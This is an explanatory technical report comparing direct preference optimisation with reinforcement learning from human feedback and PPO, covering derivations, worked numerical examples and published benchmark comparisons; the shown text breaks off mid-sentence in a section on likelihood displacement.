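# Where direct preference optimisation falls short of reinforcement learning from human feedback

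## What do RLHF and DPO do, and why were they thought equivalent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are methods for training a language model to give responses closer to what people want. Both use pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. RLHF trains a separate network to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to move the language model towards high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, much as one would train a spam filter on labelled emails, so it needs neither the scoring network nor the trials.

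OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how human comparisons between outputs served as the reward signal. DPO followed in May 2023, when *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the RLHF objective has an exact solution in theory and that a simple classification loss leads to the same solution. The timing helped because, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most "aligned" models had only learned to imitate examples. Researchers didn't find data and settings with which DPO worked until about the autumn of 2023. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then prompted a lot of research on it.

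Researchers use the term RLHF differently. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, count DPO as a "reward-free" form of RLHF and call the older method "reward-based". Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use the term only for the two-stage method, which trains a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning. This report uses the narrower meaning from here on.

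### From imitation to preferences

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over responses a policy and write it π(y | x).

Both methods usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses, such as summaries or conversational answers. Further training starts from this SFT model. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, written π_ref, and further training should keep the model close to this reference.

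Imitation requires people who can write good responses. Judging responses is often easier, as Rafailov and colleagues note, so the next step collects judgements. The SFT model produces two responses to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. This gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for "win") and a rejected response y_l (l for "lose"). In one widely used dataset, the prompt is a Reddit post and the responses are two summaries of it. In another, from Anthropic, each of 170,000 dialogues ends in two alternative replies.

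A label of this kind records only which response won. It does not record by how much, and people are not consistent, so the same two responses might get the opposite label from someone else. To get from wins to scores, both methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

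$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the differences stay the same, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

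### The two stages of RLHF

In the first stage, RLHF fits a reward model r_φ to the preference pairs. The network is typically a copy of the SFT model with one new layer on top, which outputs a single number where the language model would output a distribution over tokens. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

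This is the negative log-probability of the observed labels under the Bradley-Terry model, averaged over the dataset, and it amounts to logistic regression. If the reward model scores the preferred response at 1.5 and the rejected one at 0.5, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31.

The second stage optimises the policy against this reward model. The objective is

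$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The policy is trained to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two, multiplied by β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy could end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

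Reinforcement learning comes in because of how a language model writes. It picks whole tokens one after another, and a gradient cannot pass from the final score back through those discrete choices. The classical remedy in RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which proceeds in rounds:

1. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response. The training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token, as β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of that token.
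3. A further network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect from each point in the response. The advantage of a token is a measure of how much better things went than the value function predicted.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Then the new policy writes fresh responses, and the next round begins.

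A large update on a noisy estimate can wreck the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) therefore put a limit on each step. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of a token divided by the old policy's, and A the token's advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, for example, the objective stops growing once a good token has become 20 per cent more probable, or a bad one 20 per cent less, so the update has no incentive to go further. Taking the smaller of the two terms makes the estimate a pessimistic one. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the clipping as a cheap approximation to a trust region, a hard limit on the size of a step that earlier methods enforced at greater computational cost.

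PPO requires a lot of memory and compute. A run involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function, several of them full-sized language models, and spends much of its time generating text. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipped update but drops the value function, which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, means one fewer set of weights in memory. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

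### Deriving DPO

The derivation of DPO begins with the objective of RLHF and an arbitrary reward function r. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so for any one prompt the whole objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and since r/β is the log of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

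$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

This looks like another KL divergence, between the policy and the expression in the denominator. It would be one if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values over all responses do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), repairs that:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

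The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence from π to π*, minus log Z(x). log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

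Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793. Response C started as the least likely and ends up with more than half the probability. Response A keeps some because it was relatively likely under the reference model.

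This optimum is easy to compute by hand for three responses, but computing it for a real language model is infeasible because Z sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens alone. The formula was known before DPO, but this sum made it hard to use.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

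$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any reward function can therefore be recovered from its optimal policy, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, and the table's last column shows it for the three responses. Each value is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 1.027, so the gap between C and A is 2 in both columns.

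The Bradley-Terry model needs only such gaps. When one substitutes the expression into it, the term β log Z(x) appears once for each response in the pair, with opposite signs, and cancels:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The sum that nobody could compute has gone, and what remains is the probability of a human preference in terms of two language models. The last step puts the trainable policy π_θ in place of the unknown optimum and fits it to the labels in the way the first stage of RLHF fits a reward model:

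$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big)\Big], \qquad d_i = \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$$

Here d_w and d_l are the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, and the average runs over the preference pairs.

Partway through training with β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, a pair might have a log-ratio of +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the preferred response about 7.4 times its probability under the reference model, and the rejected response about 37 per cent of its reference probability. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The sigmoid of the margin is about 0.574, so the policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, gives the human label a 57.4 per cent chance. The loss is −log 0.574, or about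 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical and both log-ratios were zero.

A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair is weighted by β times σ(implicit reward of the rejected response − implicit reward of the preferred one). In the example the sigmoid is 0.426. It would be 0.574 if the two log-ratios were swapped, so pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order get more weight. The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight, and the resulting model answered a request for a summary with the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

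The DPO loss takes about four lines of code. Training involves no text generation, reward model or value function. Because the reference model never changes, its log-probabilities can be computed once and stored, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half.

### Why researchers took the two for equivalent

A reward model can be any function of prompt and response, whereas DPO's implicit reward must have the form β log(π/π_ref), a scaled log-ratio between two distributions. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be put in this form by adding a term that depends only on the prompt. Adding that term changes neither the preferences the function predicts nor the policy it makes optimal, so the required form does not limit which preferences or optimal policies DPO can represent. The proof requires that β is positive and that the reference model gives every response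 some probability, however small.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to expect that RLHF would not outperform DPO, despite its extra steps. Everything either method learns about human preferences comes from the labelled pairs. Passing those pairs through a reward model can lose information but cannot add any, and generating more text from the policy cannot add any either.

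In early experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could plot how much reward each method earned at a given KL divergence. DPO earned more than PPO across the whole range, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of comparisons.

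These results are good evidence that DPO works, but weaker evidence of what RLHF can do. PPO fell short in the film-review test even when given the true reward, so the fault must have been in the optimisation rather than in a reward model. In the dialogue task, the PPO model that the team found online was no better than an untuned base model, and they instead compared DPO with the best of 128 samples, as ranked by a reward model. The largest models had 6 billion parameters. Even so, several papers of the time described the two methods as equivalent, at least in theory, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) recounts.

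### What the equivalence assumes

Later work has spelled out the conditions for this equivalence. One is that the Bradley-Terry model holds, which means that a single hidden reward lies behind all the labels. This rules out circular preferences, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. Swamy and colleagues consider the assumption unreasonable when a dataset pools the judgements of many raters, as large datasets must, though like nearly everyone they adopt it for most of their analysis. RLHF and DPO in their usual forms rely on it equally, so its failure alone would not favour either.

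The reward model must also be able to represent the true reward, and the policy model must be able to represent the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues show that if both conditions hold and the data are unlimited, RLHF and DPO both attain the best possible value of the objective. The original derivation satisfies the conditions on the models by letting the policy be any distribution. A real network is more limited, and the reward model may be even more limited than the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion.

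Swamy and colleagues prove a slightly different equivalence from the one above. They assume that the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express as log-probabilities, that the policy class contains the optimum, and that both methods optimise perfectly. Under these assumptions, fitting a reward model and optimising against it leads to the same solutions as DPO, however few preference pairs there are and whatever they contain. Those solutions may still be poor policies, because finding a good one requires enough data of the right kind.

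"Of the right kind" is the question of coverage: how far the preference data include the kinds of response that a policy might give. Song and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model and define global coverage as the existence of a constant C such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi, \text{ every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y$$

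Global coverage requires the reference model to give every response a probability of at least 1/C, since a policy could put all its probability on a single response. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that this much weaker condition is sufficient for RLHF, while DPO needs global coverage.

RLHF can manage with less because it trains on responses sampled from its own policy. The KL divergence in the shared objective is an average over the policy's responses, so measuring it requires sampling from the policy. RLHF does this in every round, so the reward model scores whatever the policy has begun to write, and the penalty applies to it. DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset. Its loss includes the reference model and β, but does not directly control the probability of responses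 outside the dataset.

Rafailov and colleagues draw the pairs from the reference model, which is also where the policy starts, so this difference is small at first. People often prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from another model. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred responses and using the result as the reference model, which narrows the mismatch. In either case, the dataset stays fixed as the policy changes during training.

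*DeepSeekMath* includes a small experiment, without preference pairs, on how training on responses from an older model can limit performance. The team fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to mathematics problems. In one version the initial SFT model generated all the solutions, and in the other the current policy generated them as it improved. The two versions did about equally well early on, when the policy still resembled the SFT model. Later in training, the version using the current policy's solutions did clearly better on both benchmarks. Neither version used the DPO loss, so the gap came entirely from the source of the responses.

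## Does DPO score lower when both methods get the same preference data?

The original experiments compared DPO with PPO runs that were weak even when given the true reward. In 2024, two groups repeated the comparison with more carefully tuned PPO, giving both methods the same starting model and preference pairs. PPO usually scored higher on general assistant tasks, such as conversation and question answering, but its lead varied a lot with the measure.

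### Dialogue with Llama 2

Xu and colleagues trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They also tried iterative DPO, which applies the DPO loss to responses that the model has written and a reward model has labelled. They scored the results with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training.

The SFT model averaged 0.532 on this scorer, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so PPO's gain over the SFT model was more than twice DPO's. Iterative DPO closed about 63 per cent of the gap between DPO and PPO using the same loss as DPO. But it changed the source of both the responses and the labels, so we can't tell which change mattered. PPO's lead didn't depend on elaborate tuning, since a basic version with small batches reached 0.706. PPO also scored higher when both methods trained on only the "helpful-base" subset of the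 data, by 0.602 to 0.544.

A higher score from one reward model might only mean that PPO had learned a style that reward models score highly, so the team also had GPT-4 compare the two models' responses to 100 test prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed. PPO won 42 comparisons, DPO won 30, and 28 were ties. Human raters, four to each pair, favoured PPO by 45 to 29, with 26 ties. They agreed with GPT-4 on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with about 35 per cent expected by chance given those proportions of verdicts.

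A hundred prompts is a small sample. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the shares of prompts that PPO won and lost, the standard error of PPO's lead is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_w + p_l - (p_w - p_l)^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.42 + 0.30 - 0.12^2}{100}} \approx 0.084$$

When GPT-4 judges, PPO leads by 12 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to 28. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. When people judge, PPO leads by 16 points, with an interval from about −1 to 33, assuming that comparison also used 100 prompts. The agreement figure implies that the people and GPT-4 judged the same responses, so the two results aren't independent. A test would need nearly 400 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 12-point lead.

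The methods were even closer when each was compared with the dataset's own preferred responses. PPO beat those responses by 57 to 22, and DPO by 55 to 24. PPO also had some advantages in training. It ran for five epochs (passes over the training data) while DPO ran for two, and the team kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward on validation data. The team describes no such selection for DPO.

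### One model and five datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) matched the methods more strictly. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, and for each of five datasets trained one model with DPO and another with PPO. The reward model for PPO also had 13 billion parameters and was trained on exactly the same preference pairs as the DPO model. The PPO model then generated responses to the prompts in the same dataset. The team tuned the settings for both methods in pilot runs.

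The datasets differ in where the preferences come from. StackExchange pairs come from web users' votes, Chatbot Arena pairs from volunteers who compare chatbots on a public website, and HH-RLHF pairs from paid or recruited annotators who choose between assistant replies. Nectar and UltraFeedback are synthetic. In the version of UltraFeedback used here, the label comes from averaging separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Chatbot Arena supplied 20,465 pairs, and the team cut each of the other datasets to 60,908.

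The comparison used eleven benchmarks in six categories. The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's, in points, for the four categories where the methods differed most and for the average across all six.

| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 | +1.2 |
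| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 | +0.7 |

PPO has the higher overall average on every dataset, and Ivison and colleagues report that the overall difference is significant at the 5 per cent level in a paired t-test. They don't report a test for each category. The same test applied to the five differences in each category gives p-values of about 0.30 for reasoning, 0.05 for coding (just above the threshold), 0.41 for safety and 0.20 for truthfulness. With only five datasets, one unusual dataset can dominate an average.

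PPO's average lead in safety came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena. Training on it made both models much less safe, perhaps because its volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. DPO fell further, from the SFT model's 91.8 to 67.3, while PPO fell to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO was on average 0.2 points behind DPO. PPO's lead in coding was more consistent. It scored above the SFT model's 45.1 on all five datasets, while DPO scored below it on three, so part of PPO's lead came from DPO weakening a skill the model already had.

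PPO's overall lead of 0.7 points is small compared with other sources of variation. Ivison and colleagues report averages of both 62.2 and 61.7 for PPO trained on UltraFeedback with the same set-up, so a difference of half a point may be noise. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of method. DPO trained on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0, higher than PPO's average on any of the other four datasets.

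PPO can also use a larger reward model and extra prompts, which a strictly matched comparison with DPO leaves out. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs raised PPO's average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53 to 58 per cent. Extra prompts need no labels under PPO, because the reward model scores whatever the policy writes, whereas DPO would need labelled pairs for them. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the best model solved 62 per cent of the test problems, against 46 per cent for the SFT model.

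### Newer models

Ivison and colleagues repeated their comparison on Llama 3 8B. The SFT model averaged 61.3. DPO raised this to 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model to 64.9, and PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model to 65.8. These figures contradict their text, which describes DPO as the better method here. PPO was also less predictable. With the larger reward model and a different mix of prompts, its average dropped to 58.9, below that of the SFT model.

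In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) mainly studied whether models give better answers in conversation after writing out their reasoning. To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, PPO and GRPO, both with and without such reasoning. All three methods used the same reward model and the same set of about 7,500 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

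DPO, PPO and GRPO did not share a fixed set of preference pairs. For DPO, the starting model wrote eight responses to each prompt before training began, and the reward model's scores determined which were preferred. PPO and GRPO also used eight responses per prompt, but the current policy wrote them during training.

The table shows averages over seven benchmarks for the models that answered without written reasoning. Developers had already given the "Instruct" models preference training, and all four went through a further round of SFT first.

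| Starting model | After SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.2 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |

DPO improved every model but scored lowest each time, and it also scored lowest in the four matching runs with written reasoning. Across all eight runs, it trailed PPO by an average of 3.6 points and GRPO by 5.3. These gaps are much larger than the 0.7 points in the Tülu 2 experiments, though the two sets of results can't be compared directly. Three of the seven benchmarks here test conversation, and one of them, WildBench, has extra influence on the average because its scale runs from −100 to 100. On Llama-3.1-8B, the conversation average was 19.3 for DPO, 25.2 for PPO and 32.1 for GRPO, while the three methods were within 2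 points of one another on general knowledge.

DPO sometimes came out ahead on another benchmark, IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys simple rules, such as a ban on commas. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, DPO scored 51.4, PPO 42.0 and GRPO 36.8. With the Instruct version, DPO led PPO by nearly 9 points. On the Qwen models, DPO and PPO were about level. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute DPO's lead to the reward model, which doesn't reliably detect whether a response has followed such a rule. If they are right, PPO and GRPO may have scored lower because they were better at raising the reward, at the expense of following rules, which the reward measured poorly.

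The penalty for moving away from the reference model also differed. DPO used β = 0.1, while PPO and GRPO used a coefficient of 0.001. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the scale of the reward model's scores also affects how strongly the penalty restrains the policy. But the team did not try to equalise how far each method moved from its starting point, so some of the gap may come from these settings.

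PPO also lost its advantage in one case where Bhaskar and colleagues skipped SFT and trained a base model directly. On Qwen2.5-7B without written reasoning, DPO raised the average from 11.9 to 21.6 and GRPO raised it to 33.5, but PPO lowered it to 8.3. On Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 6.8 for DPO, 23.2 for PPO and 25.4 for GRPO. DPO still scores lower on these newer models after SFT, but PPO isn't a safe choice from every starting point. All of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because the team lacked the hardware to test larger ones.

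### What the extra points cost

Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on UltraFeedback in about 9 hours with DPO. PPO took three days, plus roughly 10 hours to train the reward model, or about nine times as long in total if the hardware was the same. Generating responses took up over 95 per cent of PPO's time.

PPO also needs more memory than DPO. If each network has 13 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights of PPO's four networks take up 104 gigabytes, compared with 52 for DPO's policy and reference model. Each network being trained needs further memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages, and PPO trains both the policy and the value function, while DPO trains only the policy.

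The team made PPO much faster by generating responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. The policy still updated after every 64 prompts, so the later responses in each batch came from a slightly outdated version of it.

| Method on UltraFeedback | Policy training time | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9 hours | 61.0 |
| PPO, 512 prompts at a time | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| PPO, 256 prompts at a time, four responses each | 32 hours | 61.4 |
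| PPO, 64 prompts at a time | 60 hours | 61.7 |

Excluding the reward model's training, the fastest version of PPO took only a little longer than DPO, but it scored practically the same as DPO. Most of PPO's lead on this dataset seems to depend on having the current policy write every response, which is the slow part of the process. The differences are small enough that some of this pattern could be chance. PPO also takes effort to tune. Training for more than one epoch sometimes made it collapse entirely, and several updates on the same batch made it unstable.

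For a developer with a limited budget, DPO on a good dataset is therefore a reasonable choice. Ivison and colleagues name Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong open models trained with DPO, while Xu and colleagues cite ChatGPT and Claude as products of PPO. Some developers combine several techniques. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, training Llama 3.1's Instruct models involved millions of examples, rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping the best for further training) and repeated rounds of preference optimisation.

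Released models are a poor guide to which method is better because their training data also differ. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta trained with SFT and PPO, averaged 57.7 in Ivison and colleagues' tests, while Tülu 2 with DPO averaged 61.0. Llama 2 Chat scored higher on truthfulness (88.0 against 69.3) but lower on reasoning (24.7 against 50.9). In the matched experiments, switching between DPO and PPO changed truthfulness by at most 8 points and reasoning by at most 5.4, so most of the difference between these two models probably comes from something other than the choice of method.

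## Why can DPO favour responses that nobody compared?

Since the DPO loss doesn't directly control the probability of responses outside its dataset, a policy could reach a low loss and still favour answers that no one has judged. Xu and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of DPO and argue that PPO is better protected against it.

### Which policies can each method reach?

For a fixed preference dataset, let Π_PPO be the set of policies that result from fitting a reward model to the data as well as possible and then optimising perfectly against that model. Let Π_DPO be the set of policies that minimise the DPO loss on the same dataset. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that Π_PPO is a proper subset of Π_DPO, so DPO can reach every policy that PPO can, plus some that PPO can't.

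DPO's derivation implies that it can reach all of PPO's solutions. The implicit reward of PPO's optimal policy predicts the labels exactly as well as the fitted reward model does, so the policy's DPO loss is as low as possible. DPO is therefore no safer for doing without a reward model. If a flaw in the best-fitting reward model leads PPO to a bad policy, that policy also minimises the DPO loss.

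To show that DPO has extra solutions, Xu and colleagues give a counter-example with three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset holds a single pair, in which y₁ beats y₂. If the policy gives y₁ a probability of a and y₂ a probability of b, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

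The loss reaches its minimum of zero when b = 0, for any positive value of a. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimises the DPO loss, although it puts 90 per cent of its probability on a response that is missing from the data and that the reference model never produces. PPO can't produce this policy because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero. PPO's solution is (1, 0, 0).

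The counter-example depends on that zero in the reference model. Real language models give every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, and the original derivation of DPO assumes the reference model does too. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define DPO so that a policy gets the worst possible score if it gives any probability to a response that has none under the reference model. This excludes (0.1, 0, 0.9). The counter-example is also unusual in having only a single pair. Because the labels never disagree, a larger reward gap always fits better, so the best fit is an infinite gap.

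The extra solutions disappear if the reference model gives every response some probability and the reward model can be any function. The reward model can then match the implicit reward of any policy that minimises the DPO loss, and PPO would arrive at that same policy. DPO and PPO therefore have identical sets of solutions, in line with the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved. The freedom that Xu and colleagues found in the DPO loss also exists in reward learning. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, make the general point that preference data usually have no unique best-fitting reward function.

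Suppose we change the example slightly, so that β = 1, the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, people prefer y₁ to y₂ 80 per cent of the time, and nobody has compared y₃ with either. A reward model fits these labels best when it scores y₁ higher than y₂ by log 4, or 1.386, for example with scores of +0.693 and −0.693. These labels don't determine the score of y₃, so the table shows the optimal policy for four possible scores.

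| Reward for y₃ | Probability of y₁ | Probability of y₂ | Probability of y₃ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.735 | 0.184 | 0.082 | 0.500 |
| 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.137 | 0.034 | 0.829 | 0.500 |
| 4.62 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.500 |

In every row y₁ is four times as probable as y₂, which is all that the DPO loss requires. Both (0.72, 0.18, 0.10) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.90) are perfect solutions for DPO, and also for RLHF, given a reward model that fits the data equally well. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DPO is worse than RLHF in any realistic setting.

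### What still separates the methods

The data don't determine the score of y₃, so the score depends on how a network generalises from the responses it was trained on. RLHF's reward model and DPO's implicit reward may extrapolate differently, even when trained on the same pairs.

The other difference is that RLHF computes a KL penalty on responses that the policy samples during training. Suppose the policy has drifted to (0.08, 0.02, 0.90), and the reward model gives y₃ a score of 0. The policy's average reward is 0.04 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 1.78, so its RLHF objective is −1.74, compared with 0.20 for the policy (0.72, 0.18, 0.10). PPO would sample y₃ nine times out of ten, and each sample would receive a reward of 0 and a penalty of log 9, or about 2.2, so the updates would lower y₃'s probability. The DPO loss is 0.500 at both policies, with zero gradient, so DPO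 training would leave the drifted policy unchanged.

Sampling lets RLHF correct drift that the reward model doesn't favour, but it can't correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model gives y₃ a score of 4, the reward outweighs the penalty until y₃ reaches a probability of 0.83.

Xu and colleagues tested these ideas on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses to each. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks, and every prompt had one correct response. The preference dataset covered only a few of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of some responses absent from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave high scores to some absent responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the correct policy.

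The result fits the account above, but it is a single small demonstration. With only eight responses to a prompt, PPO can try them all, which is impossible with text. Xu and colleagues credit the KL penalty for PPO's success, but they report no PPO run without the penalty on this problem, so PPO may have succeeded because the reward network generalised better. A later section covers their tests of mismatched data on real language models.

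### Why the preferred response can lose probability

DPO can also move probability away from the response that people chose. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

The loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one gave a loss of 0.554. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 give the same loss, even though the preferred response has then fallen to about 14 per cent of its reference probability and the rejected one to less than 1 per cent.

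The gradient shows when this happens. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses with respect to the network's weights. A DPO step moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l. For a small step on a single pair, the change in the preferred response's log-probability is proportional to

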